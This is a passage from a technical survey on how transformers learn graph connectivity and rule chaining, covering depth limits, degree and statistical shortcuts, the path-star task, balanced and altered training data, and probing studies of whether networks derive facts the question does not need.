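where n is the number of vertices, W_ℓ contains the learned weights, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The expression inside ReLU gives an attention score for each pair of vertices, and the last multiplication copies information according to those scores. At the end, the network adds up its n × n blocks and predicts a connection wherever the total is positive.

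If W_ℓ is the identity matrix, the layer in effect multiplies three copies of h together. A block that holds M^m therefore produces one that holds M^m · M^m · M^m = M^(3m). The chain A–B–C–D is small enough to check by hand.

```
        M            M²           M³
     A B C D      A B C D      A B C D
A    1 1 0 0      2 2 1 0      4 5 3 1
B    1 1 1 0      2 3 2 1      5 7 6 3
C    0 1 1 1      1 2 3 2      3 6 7 5
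D    0 0 1 1      0 1 2 2      1 3 5 4
```

A and D are three edges apart, so their entry is 0 in M and M² but 1 in M³. A single layer gets there by comparing A's row of M with every row. It shares two neighbours with itself, two with B's row, one with C's and none with D's, which gives the scores 2, 2, 1 and 0. Adding up the rows with these weights gives 2 × (1,1,0,0) + 2 × (1,1,1,0) + 1 × (0,1,1,1) = (4,5,3,1), and the final 1 connects A to D. (The identity matrix and the factor 1/n change the numbers but not which of them are positive.)

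Pointer doubling no more than doubles the distance at each layer because each vertex reads from a vertex inside its own set. Here A reads from C, which is outside A's set, because their sets overlap. Two sets that each cover m edges can overlap when their vertices are up to 2m apart, and copying the other set adds another m. The distance therefore triples with each layer, reaching 3 edges after one layer, 9 after two and 27 after three.

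This version of the method relies on edges that work in both directions. In the running example, D→E and K→E both end at E, so the sets {D, E} and {K, E} overlap, but D does not lead to K. With one-way rules, each vertex would need to store both the vertices it can reach and those that can reach it.

Ye and colleagues prove that a network with L layers can solve every graph whose diameter, the largest distance between two connected vertices, is at most 3^L. They also prove that this limit is exact if the weights are not negative and the graph has enough vertices. If some layer gives a positive score to two unconnected vertices in some graph, the part of the graph responsible for the error is small. This leaves room for a separate path of 3^L + 1 edges, and the network still makes the error on the new graph. If no layer makes such an error, the distance information travels can at most triple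 with each layer, so the network fails to detect that the two ends of that path are connected.

The limit also appeared in trained networks whose weights could be negative. Disentangled and standard transformers with two layers were reliable only up to a distance of 9, and disentangled transformers with three layers only up to 27. Neighbouring chains of ten vertices contain no distance above 9, so the two-layer network had enough capacity for the test it failed.

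### How the training graphs favour one rule or the other

The same attention layer can also compute a rule based on degree. Ye and colleagues prove that if each layer treats all vertex labels alike, its weights split into two parts. The first part matches each vertex only with itself, as the identity matrix does, so the score for two vertices depends on the neighbours they share. This part computes powers of M. The second part matches every vertex with every other and multiplies the two row totals, so the score is the product of the two degrees even if the vertices share no neighbours.

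Each vertex counts as its own neighbour, so in the chain A–B–C–D the rows of A and D each add up to 2, and the degree score is 4. Removing the edge B–C disconnects A from D, but the score remains 4.

Training strengthens or weakens the degree part depending on the sign of

Σ D_ij over unconnected pairs − Σ D_ij · (1 − p_ij)/p_ij over connected pairs,

averaged over the training graphs. Here p_ij is the predicted probability that i and j are connected, and D_ij is how much strengthening the degree part would raise their score. A positive total weakens the degree part, and a negative total strengthens it.

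Distance matters because of the factor (1 − p)/p. Once matrix powers have given a connected pair a probability of 0.99, the factor is about 0.01, and the pair barely strengthens the degree rule. A connected pair beyond the network's reach might still have a probability of 0.05, which makes the factor 19. Such pairs strengthen the degree rule because the network can predict them only by using it. Unconnected pairs weaken the rule because it wrongly connects them.

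Early in training, nearly all connected pairs have low probabilities, so both the matrix part and the degree part of the weights grow. In a one-layer network trained on eight-vertex graphs, this phase lasted about 200 of 10,000 steps. After that, the matrix part grew and the degree part shrank but did not vanish. When Ye and colleagues left out graphs with a diameter above 3, the matrix part accounted for nearly 100% of the weights' squared size.

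### Restricting the training graphs

The same change worked for standard transformers. Ye and colleagues trained the two-layer network from the first experiment again, using only random graphs with a diameter of at most 9. It generalised to two separate chains of up to ten vertices, where the network trained on unrestricted graphs failed, and it also improved on two cliques. The evidence for these standard networks is their accuracy on unfamiliar graphs, whereas the separation of the weights into two parts applies to the disentangled version.

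The restriction does not have to be perfect, since disentangled transformers still solved the chains when a small proportion of the training graphs exceeded their capacity. It can also be too strict. One-layer networks relied on node degree when training included distances of 4, but when the maximum diameter was 2, they did not learn to handle longer chains.

This helps explain why adding layers to the original network did not make it generalise. The capacity limit alone does not explain this. A three-layer network can cover 27 edges, and no distance in a 20-vertex graph exceeds 19, so every training graph is within capacity. Ye and colleagues conclude that training must also include graphs right at the capacity limit. Random 20-vertex graphs cannot reach the three-layer limit, so a deeper network may never have to learn the full method.

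### Two graphs with the same degrees

Chains and cliques differ from random graphs in many ways, so a model's failure on them does not by itself show that the degree rule is the cause. A more specific test keeps every degree the same and changes only which vertices are connected.

| | One ring of six | Two rings of three |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | A–B, B–C, C–D, D–E, E–F, F–A | A–B, B–C, C–A, D–E, E–F, F–D |
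| Degree of every vertex | 2 | 2 |
| Degree score for A and D | 3 × 3 = 9 | 3 × 3 = 9 |
| A's row of M³ | 7, 6, 3, 2, 3, 6 | 9, 9, 9, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and D connected | yes | no |

A network that uses only degrees must give the same answer for both graphs, so it gets exactly one of them right. More layers would not help, because the row totals stay equal (both rows of M³ add up to 27). A network that computes matrix powers can tell the graphs apart with just one layer, since the entry for D is 2 in one graph and 0 in the other.

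The test also works for one-way rules. If each edge is replaced with a rule in the direction listed, with A as a fact and D as the query, D follows from the first set of rules but not from the second, even though every statement in both sets is the premise of one rule and the conclusion of another.

In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) used rings in this way to show that a transformer was relying on a degree rule for one-way edges. They trained it on random graphs with 24 vertices and 24 edges, where half the queried pairs were connected by a path of one to four edges. Its accuracy was about 80%, since it classified every connected pair correctly but only about 60% of the unconnected pairs. On graphs made of rings, it always answered "connected" and scored 50%, even when the path had only two edges.

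A simple rule does just as well as the network on the random graphs. It answers "not connected" if the start has no outgoing edge or the goal has no incoming edge, and "connected" otherwise, and it is right about 82% of the time. Nearly all of the network's "not connected" answers fit this rule. Those answers are sound, since no path can leave a vertex without outgoing edges or reach one without incoming edges. The errors come from treating every other pair as connected.

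### Why long rings are hard to learn

Abbe and colleagues turned such pairs into a training problem called the cycle task. Each graph has 2n vertices and is either one ring, with the queried vertices n edges apart, or two rings of n vertices, with one queried vertex in each ring. The table above shows the case n = 3.

Without the degree clue, the network did not readily learn to search, and the number of training steps needed for 95% accuracy rose steeply with n. A network with 10 million parameters failed at n = 7, where the graphs have only 14 vertices, even after 100,000 steps of 512 new examples each.

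Abbe and colleagues' explanation is that no small part of the input contains information about the answer, because any n − 1 edges are equally likely to come from one ring or two. They define the globality degree as the number of tokens that a network must combine to gain a useful amount of information about the answer, beyond what the token frequencies provide. For the cycle task, this number is at least n. A network that has learned to follow only some of the edges still does no better than chance, so it gets little signal during training that it is making progress.

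"How Far Can Transformers Reason? The Globality Barrier and Inductive Scratchpad" conjectures that ordinary transformers can efficiently learn to beat chance only if the globality degree stays constant as the problem grows. It also proves, under technical assumptions about the network and its training, that training fails on a variant where the graph is either one ring or three. Both results concern what a transformer can learn, not what it can compute. At n = 7, the vertices are close enough together that two layers of the matrix method are enough.

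Easier examples can supply the missing signal. When the training data mixed rings of all sizes from n = 2 to n = 7, the network learned the sizes in order and began to succeed at n = 7 within 30,000 steps. Random graphs also contain short paths from which a network can start, but unlike the mixed rings, they include the degree clue.

Writing out the steps also helps. A network that wrote out a depth-first search learned the cycle task easily, because each step depends on only a few tokens. But when all its training examples took 6 steps, it failed on examples that took 12, even though the graphs had the same number of vertices. It generalised once Abbe and colleagues made each step depend only on the question and the previous step.

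### Reading the answer off its own beginning

The path-star task shows that training a network to write out a path can also keep it from learning the difficult part. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) used star graphs with arms of equal length and trained the network to write the whole path from the centre to the end of one arm.

In a graph with the paths A→B→C→D→E and A→F→G→H→I, if the goal is E, the answer is B, C, D, E. During training, the network predicts each vertex with the correct earlier ones in its input, a standard method called teacher forcing. To predict C, it only has to find the edge that starts at B, and it can predict D from C in the same way. Only the choice between B and F depends on the goal.

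Bachmann and Nagarajan call this lookup the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its trainer. The lookup is a valid step, but it lets the network fit most of the answer without learning to search. The network then has only one token per example from which to learn the whole search backward from E, and an error in any step of that search spoils the result.

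On stars with d arms, accuracy was about 1/d, which is what guessing the first vertex would give. This held for small transformers trained from random weights, for pretrained GPT-2 Large, and for Mamba, which is not a transformer. The test graphs had the same shape as the training graphs, so unfamiliar structure did not cause the low accuracy. When Bachmann and Nagarajan supplied a randomly chosen first vertex, the networks almost always followed that vertex's arm to its end, even if it was the wrong arm.

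Training the networks to write the path in reverse solved the problem, as it did in Maltoni and Ferrara's experiment with trees. Replacing the earlier answer tokens with uninformative ones also worked on some of the easier graphs, but in most cases the networks could not even fit the training data. Bachmann and Nagarajan saw the failure as evidence against using next-token prediction to learn planning.

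### When the path-star task becomes learnable

Arvid Frydenlund reached a different conclusion in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*. He trained small eight-layer transformers with a causal mask on 100 million newly generated examples. The original task still defeated them, even on graphs with nine vertices. Several modest changes made it learnable on small graphs:

- hiding or replacing some of the earlier answer tokens during training;
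- training each position to rank all the remaining vertices of the path, and not only to predict the next one;
- training on trees with extra branches, then testing on stars;
- naming a random vertex on the path as the goal, and not always the last one;
- mixing arms of different lengths.

The last two changes leave the lookup available, so preventing it cannot be essential. Frydenlund argues that the changes all create easier versions of the same search. If the goal is sometimes C, the network can learn to choose B from the single edge B→C, then extend the method to D and E. This would also explain why Saparov and colleagues' networks learned to search, since their training graphs varied in shape and distance.

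One of his failed attempts suggests that the choice between arms is not the main difficulty. He had networks begin by listing each arm's first vertex with its last vertex. They learned which vertices belonged in the list and how to sort them, but usually could not match the two ends of an arm, although this only requires following edges. Only 4 of 80 such runs learned the task. The causal mask adds to the difficulty, because the task became learnable without any of the changes above when the edges of each arm appeared in order.

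None of the methods kept working as the arms became longer or more numerous, and the results depended on training details. Under conditions closer to the original ones, with a fixed set of examples and more possible vertex labels, naming a random vertex as the goal succeeded in only 3 of 20 runs. Frydenlund leaves open why networks need the easier cases at all.

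## Statistical features as a substitute for chaining rules

Problems with facts and rules contain clues similar to the degree clue in *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity*. The number of rules, the number of facts and the number of times the query appears correlate with whether the query is provable. A network can use these features to score well without chaining any rules.

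### Two ways to sample the same problems

*On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this with a class of problems called SimpleLogic. Each problem has 5 to 30 statements, up to four times as many rules, one to three premises per rule, and a depth of at most six. The statements are adjectives whose meaning is irrelevant, as in "If lonely, then tame".

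Drawing uniformly from all such problems would not be very useful, because more than 99.99% of them have 30 statements and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues instead used two other methods, rule-priority and label-priority sampling. Rule-priority sampling chooses the rules and then computes the answer. Label-priority sampling decides which statements are true and then chooses the rules. Vompa and Tammet later adapted rule-priority sampling for their random problems and label-priority sampling for their layered problems.

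Either method can produce any SimpleLogic problem. They differ only in how often they produce each one.

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT, a pretrained transformer in which every position can attend to every other. They first proved that a BERT with n layers can solve every problem that needs at most n − 2 rounds of forward chaining. In their construction, the first layer gathers each rule into one vector. In each later layer, three attention heads, one per premise, check whether the rule's premises are established. Each head returns a value between 0.8 and 1 if its premise is established, and between 0 and 0.2 if it is not. The feed-forward network then adds the three values and marks the conclusion as established if the total is at least 2.4. Three established premises always reach that total, while two established premises and a missing one add up to at most 2.2. A rule with only two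 premises, such as C∧G→J, gets a third that is always true.

The standard 12-layer BERT can therefore handle a depth of ten, more than the six that SimpleLogic requires, so if a trained BERT fails, the cause is not a lack of capacity.

### High accuracy that does not transfer

Zhang and colleagues trained BERT on problems from each method, generating 80,000 problems per depth. They also trained a version on a mixture and tested it on a variant of label-priority sampling that gives queries more alternative proofs. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at each depth.

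| Trained on | Tested on | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-priority | Rule-priority | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 98.3 | 97.5 | 95.5 |
| Rule-priority | Label-priority | 99.8 | 99.8 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 90.4 | 75.0 | 57.3 |
| Label-priority | Rule-priority | 97.3 | 66.9 | 53.0 | 54.2 | 59.5 | 65.6 | 69.2 |
| Label-priority | Label-priority | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.7 | 99.7 | 99.0 |
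| Both | Both | 99.9 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 98.1 | 95.6 |
| Both | Label-priority variant | 98.1 | 97.2 | 92.5 | 80.3 | 65.8 | 55.6 | 55.2 |

The rules of logic are the same in every row, so a network that had learned to apply them should do equally well on all the test sets. Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT did not learn to reason.

For the network trained on rule-priority problems, that conclusion may be too strong. It solved 96.0% of label-priority problems at a depth of three, so it may have learned to chain a few rules and relied on other features when the proof was longer. This explanation is less plausible for the network trained on label-priority problems. Its accuracy on rule-priority problems was close to chance at a depth of two and rose as the problems became deeper. If it had chained correctly until it ran out of layers, its accuracy would have been high on shallow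 problems and fallen on deeper ones.

### Why more rules make a query more likely to be provable

Adding a rule never makes a provable statement unprovable. If the running example contained only the facts A and F, two of its ten statements would be provable. Adding the eight rules in the order listed raises the number to nine, because every rule except K→E makes one more statement provable. The probability that a randomly chosen query is provable therefore rises from 20% to 90%.

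The same happens with random rules. Suppose there are ten statements, two of them facts, and each rule has one premise. There are 10 × 9 = 90 possible rules, and for any query that is not a fact, two of them prove it directly from a fact. If a generator draws r rules independently, the probability that a random query is provable is at least

0.2 + 0.8 · (1 − (88/90)^r).

This gives 20% with no rules, 36% with 10, 49% with 20 and 67% with 40. The true probabilities are higher because the formula ignores proofs with more than one step.

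In Zhang and colleagues' rule-priority data, the query was provable in 49.9% of problems with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80, so a solver could answer most 80-rule problems correctly just by counting the rules. The number of rules also correlated with the answer in label-priority and uniformly sampled problems. Zhang and colleagues argue that the correlation will appear in any dataset not deliberately built to avoid it.

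Other features' correlations with provability change more between the two methods, which helps explain why accuracy falls sharply. In Vompa and Tammet's versions of the two datasets, the number of times the query occurs correlates with provability at 0.431 in random problems but −0.068 in layered ones. For the ratio of rules to facts, the correlation goes from −0.139 to 0.437. A network that learned to use these features on one dataset would make errors on the other.

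### The cost of removing features

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a rule-priority dataset in which provable and unprovable queries were equally common at every rule count up to 80. At a depth of six, the original network's accuracy fell from 95.5% to 88.3% on the balanced dataset. A network trained on the balanced data scored 68.1% on label-priority problems of that depth, compared with 57.3% for the original. The number of rules therefore explained part of the gap, but most of it remained.

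Balancing this one feature required generating 5.6 million problems and discarding nine-tenths of them. Removing several features at once requires generating many more problems, because together the features predict the answer better. The table shows what happens as the researchers fix more features of a rule-priority problem. The branching factor is the average length of the rules, with facts counted as rules of length one.

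| Fixed features | Provable queries | Minimum problems generated per problem kept |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75 | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| 15 facts, branching factor 2.65 to 2.75, 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

In the middle row, only 25 of every 1,000 problems have an unprovable query. A balanced set can keep those 25 and 25 provable ones, or one problem in 20. Balancing each further feature discards more problems, and there is no complete list of features, since any combination of them may be informative. Zhang and colleagues conclude that removing all of them is infeasible.

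However, the calculation behind that conclusion assumes that researchers generate problems at random and discard the surplus. They can avoid this waste by altering each problem so that its answer changes but its features stay almost the same.

### Near-identical problems with opposite answers

Vompa and Tammet do this for every problem in their training data. To make a provable query in a random problem unprovable, their program removes rules or facts one at a time until the proof fails, choosing removals that preserve as much logical depth as possible. It usually adds a replacement after each removal. A replacement rule has the same conclusion as the old one, but its premises do not complete a proof.

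In the running example, the program could replace D→E with H∧K→E. The problem still has eight rules, two of which conclude E, but E is no longer provable because nothing establishes K. To make an unprovable query provable, the program adds a rule that completes a proof and removes another rule with the same conclusion. Replacing K→E with D→E in the altered problem would make E provable again.

An altered problem has nearly the same features as the original but the opposite answer, so correlations in the altered data tend to have the opposite sign. Combining the two sets largely cancels out the correlations, as these figures for random problems show.

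| Feature | Original | Altered | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.277 | −0.247 | 0.019 |
| Occurrences of the query | 0.431 | −0.298 | 0.078 |
| Rules that conclude the query | 0.486 | −0.270 | 0.131 |
| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.139 | −0.024 | −0.100 |

This improved accuracy with some kinds of other training data but not with others. The next table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct for eight-layer networks trained on random problems, with and without the altered copies. All the problems are within the range of depth and size used in training.

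| Training | Random, without copies | Random, with copies | Layered, without copies | Layered, with copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, causal mask | 87.9 | 55.7 | 56.8 | 58.2 |
| Answers only, no mask within the problem | 89.2 | 83.3 | 56.8 | 65.6 |
| Answers and written proofs, no mask within the problem | 98.4 | 98.4 | 81.0 | 85.7 |

The first row is the clearest sign that the network relied on statistical features. Without the altered copies, it answered 87.9% of random problems correctly but did little better than chance on layered ones. With the copies, it did little better than chance on both. Vompa and Tammet argue that a network that can reduce its errors only through such features has nothing to learn from without them. Across all the settings without written proofs, adding the copies lowered accuracy on random problems by an average of 27.5 percentage points.

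The altered copies helped when used with written proofs, which provide another signal. In a separate comparison over three runs, average accuracy on layered problems rose from 76.9% to 85.2%, and results varied much less between runs. The improvement was almost the same when Vompa and Tammet halved the number of original problems to keep the total constant, so the extra data cannot account for it.

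Some clues remain in the combined data, such as the number of rules that conclude the query, which has a correlation of 0.131 with the answer. Vompa and Tammet also point out that a network might learn to tell altered problems from originals, then apply the original correlation to the originals and its reverse to the altered problems. A correlation near zero in the combined data does not rule this out.

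Balancing the data can itself introduce a clue to whether a query is provable. Zhang and colleagues balanced unprovable queries by how far a backward search had to go before it failed. In random problems, this left most unprovable queries with few rounds of forward chaining, so a long forward derivation was evidence that the query was provable. Vompa and Tammet therefore count the rounds until nothing new can be derived.

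The generator in *How Deep Can LLMs Learn to Reason?* (2026) gives the predicates new random names in every problem and creates unprovable queries by corrupting a randomly chosen fact or rule in the proof tree. The random choice prevents the position of the corrupted statement from revealing the answer.

Without such precautions, very simple rules can do well. *JustLogic* (2025), a benchmark whose answers are true, false or uncertain, reports two examples. The first rule scores 71.8% by answering "uncertain" if the queried statement does not appear in the text and otherwise deciding from the wording of negations. The second scores 66.4% without using the premises.

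### Familiar calculations and familiar order

A network could also succeed by recognising parts of a solution it has seen before. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) proposes that transformers solve multi-step problems largely in this way, which it calls linearized subgraph matching. In the running example, a network that had often seen A, A→B and B→C together might recall C without applying either rule.

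"Faith and Fate: Limits of Transformers on Compositionality" studied GPT-3, ChatGPT and GPT-4 on multiplication, logic puzzles and an optimisation problem, and represented each solution as a graph of intermediate results. GPT-3 did almost perfectly on problem sizes it had trained on but failed on larger ones, even when it had learned to write out the steps. For multiplication and the optimisation problem, the researchers also counted how often the full calculation behind each intermediate result appeared in the training data. These calculations appeared there much more often when the model's final answer was correct.

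This evidence is only correlational, since Dziri and colleagues had no access to the models' activations. They also searched the training data for the steps the model had written. Wrong steps are unlikely to appear in correct training data, so some of the difference would exist even if the model did not rely on matching. The models are also long out of date.

A later experiment suggests that networks can sometimes handle combinations missing from their training. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) trained a transformer on chains of operations on binary numbers, leaving out particular pairs of operations. Its accuracy was 88% to 94% on the familiar chains and 28.2% to 73.2% on four of the omitted pairs. The hardest of the four began with a right shift, which discards the last digit. Because different inputs then give the same result, a network can fit the training examples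 without learning exactly what the omitted pair requires.

The order of the premises can matter just as much. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on additions and subtractions modulo 23, with one to five steps and no written reasoning. When the steps always appeared in the order of calculation, the network solved every test problem with one to five steps, 99% of those with six, and nearly 90% of those with seven.

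Activation patching indicated that this network worked step by step. Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps, sometimes changing the result of the second step and sometimes keeping it the same. When the result stayed the same, replacing activations after that step had little effect, as expected if the network passes on the result and not the original numbers.

A network trained on the same problems with the steps shuffled did much worse. It solved only about 40% of five-step problems, and its errors followed a pattern. Consider

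a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b.

The correct value of c is 9, and combining the numbers with their signs gives the same result (6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9). If the middle step is b = 3 − a, the same procedure still gives 9, but the correct value is −1, or 22 modulo 23. On five-step problems in forward order, the network's accuracy was 92% when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did. The accuracy of the network trained on a fixed order varied only slightly, even on seven-step problems.

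The causal mask is another possible explanation, since it may have made learning from shuffled steps harder. But the network also failed when the test problems were in forward order, where the mask is no obstacle, and the effect of subtracted variables specifically suggests that the network was combining numbers. Lin and colleagues found a similar effect in language models from 2024. On three-step problems, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when two steps subtracted a variable.

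### Two meanings of "shortcut"

Combining the numbers is valid if no variable is subtracted. It is faster than working step by step because a network can add all the numbers in parallel. In this report, it counts as a shortcut only when the network applies it to problems where it is invalid.

Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, use the word for methods that are always valid. They study systems with a finite number of states, in which each new state depends on the previous one and the next input:

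q_t = δ(q_(t−1), σ_t).

Applying this formula directly to T inputs takes T successive steps. A shortcut, as they define it, produces the same states with a number of layers that grows more slowly than T.

In a simple example, input 1 flips a light switch and input 0 leaves it alone. A network can combine neighbouring instructions instead of tracking the switch through every input. Two flips cancel out, while a flip followed by no change is still a flip. Each round of combining halves the number of instructions, so 100 inputs take seven rounds. Path merging shortens a chain of one-premise rules in the same way. An even faster method for the switch is to count the ones and check whether the total is odd, which a single layer can do.

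Liu and colleagues prove that a method with about log T layers exists for every such system, but the vectors may need as many dimensions as there are states. If the state is the set of statements established so far, a problem with 30 statements has 2^30 possible states, or about a billion. The theorem therefore does not provide a practical way to shorten proofs with multi-premise rules.

In experiments with 19 systems and sequences of 100 inputs, transformers with at most 16 layers predicted the states with more than 99% accuracy in the best of 20 runs. But accuracy dropped on longer sequences and on sequences with a different proportion of ones. Counting explains this drop for the switch. In training, half the inputs were ones on average, so almost every complete sequence contained 35 to 65 ones. A network that counts correctly can still give the wrong answer for an unusual total if it has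 rarely had to classify such totals as odd or even.

Liu and colleagues use this to connect the two meanings, since a valid parallel method that a network has only partly learned can behave like a statistical shortcut, which is accurate on familiar data but unreliable elsewhere. Failure on unfamiliar problems therefore does not show that a network was matching surface features. When they trained transformers to write down the successive states and to favour recent tokens, the networks learned the step-by-step method instead and remained accurate on both kinds of unfamiliar sequence.

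## Whether transformers derive facts the question does not need

A network that chains rules may derive more facts than the question requires. In the running example, G, H and J follow from the premises but are not used in the proof of E. Whether a network can leave them out depends partly on where the question appears in the prompt.

### What the position of the question allows

A causal mask prevents each position from attending to later ones, so if the query comes after the premises, the vectors at the premise positions are identical whether the prompt asks about E, H or J. If the network derives H at those positions, it does so regardless of the question. Computation that depends on the question can begin only at the query, in the last few positions of the prompt.

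This makes it useful for the network to prepare for several questions at once. If the training questions are sometimes about E and sometimes about H, anything derived in advance will be useful for some of them. A network that starts only after the query has to fit the whole search into the layers at the final positions. Brinkmann and colleagues' tree network uses both methods. Its deduction heads work up the tree from the goal at the last position, and it builds chains at its register tokens before the goal appears.

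If the query comes before the premises, the premise positions can read it, so the network could compute selectively there, but the order of the premises still limits this. With the query E first and the rules in their original order, the position of A→B can read E but not B→C, C→D or D→E, so nothing yet distinguishes B, which leads to E, from G, which doesn't. If D→E came first, followed by C→D and B→C, the network could mark D, C and B as useful in turn.

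Neither restriction applies to networks without a mask, such as Saparov and colleagues'.

### Arithmetic with unneeded quantities

*Physics of Language Models* (2024) provides the most detailed evidence on whether transformers derive unneeded facts. Ye, Xu and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from random weights on synthetic arithmetic problems that resemble school exercises. One of the easier problems has six sentences about the classrooms and backpacks in two schools, and asks how many backpacks Central High has. Two of the sentences are about the number of classrooms at Riverview High, which is irrelevant to the answer.

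The generator first builds a graph of which quantities depend on which others, then describes it in sentences and shuffles them. Some quantities have no sentence of their own, so the network has to work them out from others. For example, the number of backpacks at Central High has to be computed from the number of film studios there and the number of backpacks in each studio. All arithmetic is modulo 23, which keeps the numbers small.

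The running example translates into this format if each rule becomes a formula. (K→E has to go, because each quantity has only one definition.)

- A = 3, F = 5
- B = A + 1, C = B + 2, D = 2 × C, E = D + 4
- G = F + 2, H = G + 3, J = C + G

Training solutions contain only the quantities that the answer needs, ordered so that each can be computed from those before it. If the question asks for E, the solution reads A = 3, B = 4, C = 6, D = 12, E = 16, and omits F, G, H and J.

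Ye and colleagues trained networks on medium problems with solutions of up to 15 operations and tested them on solutions of up to 23. For hard problems, the limits were 21 in training and 32 in testing. Accuracy was about 99% within the trained lengths and fell to around 80% on the longest problems. Memorisation cannot plausibly explain this success, since even the medium problems with 15 operations have at least 7 billion solution templates, and no test problem shared a template with the training data.

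Correct written solutions contained almost no unneeded quantities, with an average of 0.00 per solution to two decimal places. The average rose to at most 0.44 when Ye and colleagues drew a new question at random for a finished problem, which produces problems unlike those in training.

Leaving out unneeded facts requires looking ahead, as writing any proof does. Once the solution contains A and B, the network can reliably write C rather than F next only if it already has information that E depends on C and not on F.

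### Six properties inside the network

Ye and colleagues looked for this information with probes for six properties. The last column of the table shows how these properties apply to the example, at the point where the solution contains A and B.

| Property | What the probe has to determine | Correct answers in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Necessary | whether the answer needs the quantity | C yes, G no |
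| Dependency | whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through others | J on F yes, E on F no |
| Known | whether the solution already contains the quantity | B yes, C no |
| Value | the quantity's value, or "not computed" | B is 4, H is "not computed" |
| Ready | whether the next sentence could compute the quantity | C and F yes, G no |
| Ready and necessary | whether both conditions hold | C yes, F no |

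They tested dependency at the end of the problem, before the question if the question came last. They tested necessity after both the problem and the question, and the other four properties at the start of the solution and after each of its sentences.

All six probes were highly accurate, surprisingly even for quantities that the answer does not need. For these quantities, the dependency and readiness probes were right at least 98.4% of the time on problems within the trained lengths, and at least 97.3% on longer ones. These figures hold for "yes" and "no" cases separately, which matters because a probe that always answered "no" would be right about 83% of the time on dependency.

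Probes still decoded the unneeded dependencies with at least 97.8% accuracy when the question came first, although the network could have used the question to ignore some of them. The shuffled sentence order may be part of the reason, since the network often processes a sentence before the ones that would show whether it is needed.

The position of the question affected how well the network identified the necessary quantities. The table gives the necessity probe's percentage accuracy on the original questions and on questions drawn at random afterwards.

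| Problems | Original question, last | Original question, first | New question, last | New question, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, 15 operations | 99.8 | 99.9 | 93.4 | 98.5 |
| Medium, 23 operations | 94.7 | 99.2 | 95.9 | 98.2 |
| Hard, 21 operations | 99.6 | 99.8 | 89.6 | 96.6 |
| Hard, 32 operations | 95.5 | 99.3 | 92.0 | 97.2 |

Accuracy stayed high in every test when the question came first, but dropped by up to ten points on new questions when the question came last. A network that reads the question last may process the premises in ways that suit the kinds of questions common in its training data. The causal mask hides the actual question from the premise positions, but does not prevent this.

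The necessity probe's errors also often matched the network's. On medium problems with 15 operations and a new question at the end, the network's solutions contained 332 unneeded quantities, and the probe wrongly classified 227 of them as necessary. The information the probe detects therefore seems closely related to whatever determines the next step, although this is a correlation.

### How the probe obtains its answer

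The probe has to cover any quantity or pair of quantities that the problem describes, and an ordinary probe on the network's normal input does not work well for this. Ye and colleagues therefore cut the text off at the point of interest and append the names of the quantities being tested between two special markers. They run the network on this extended input and train a linear classifier on the last layer's vector at the closing marker.

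The network's weights stay frozen, apart from a small trainable change to the layer that turns tokens into vectors. This change has rank 8, so it can alter those vectors in only eight independent directions. It lets the network adapt to the new markers but leaves little room for learning the task. As a control, the researchers trained the same probe on a network with random weights. The probe did much worse, so the ability must come mainly from the trained network.

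The control does not show when the network works out the dependency. The appended names pass through all 12 layers, and the network can read the whole problem as it processes them. If the names are H and F, the network could trace H back through G to F at that point, much as it would trace a quantity named in a question. The probe would then succeed even if the premise positions contained only the individual sentences. High accuracy shows that the trained network can determine any dependency when the input names the two quantities. It is weaker evidence for Ye and colleagues' claim that the network has computed all the dependencies before anyone asks about them.

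In a further experiment, early layers identified only necessary quantities close to the one in the question, while later layers also identified more distant ones. This suggests that the network traces dependencies over several layers, but it does not show whether the tracing begins before the question. If the network gradually built a list of dependencies before the question, the same pattern would appear, because a position in layer 5 can read only what earlier positions contained after layer 4.

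Depth also affected accuracy. A 20-layer network with vectors of length 576 averaged 94.0% across the tests, while a four-layer network with vectors of length 1,920 averaged 68.6%, although it had about twice as many parameters. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the planning the network must do before writing each step.

### Dependency is not value

The structure of the problem makes H depend on G, and G on F, whatever the value of F. To derive H, the network has to use F = 5 to obtain G = 7, and then H = 10. The dependency results do not indicate that the network ever computes this value of H.

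The value probe could not have found a derived value for H either. It is trained to answer "not computed" for any quantity that the solution has not yet computed. H never appears in a correct solution for E, so the probe learns to give that answer for H at every step. Even if the network had internally derived the value 10 for H, the probe would be marked wrong for reporting it. Readiness is closer to derivation, but it too means only that the network could compute the quantity next.

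Recording how rules connect differs less from deriving facts when each rule has only one premise. In a chain of such rules, a network that has recorded a path from F to H only needs to check that F is a fact, and it could postpone that check until it is asked about H. Path merging can similarly produce the rule F→H without establishing H. The difference is larger with rules such as C∧G→J, because J depends on F whether or not C is true.

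Ye and colleagues describe computing all the dependencies as a skill beyond what the training data require, since the solutions use only the necessary ones. This is true for a single problem, but across many problems any dependency may be needed. Working them out early is therefore useful to a network that reads the question last, and may be ordinary preparation for a question it has not yet seen.

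The study also does not test whether the network uses these dependencies. Testing this would require changing the information at the premise positions, for example so that E appeared to depend on F, and checking whether the solution then included F.

### When the values of unneeded variables become readable

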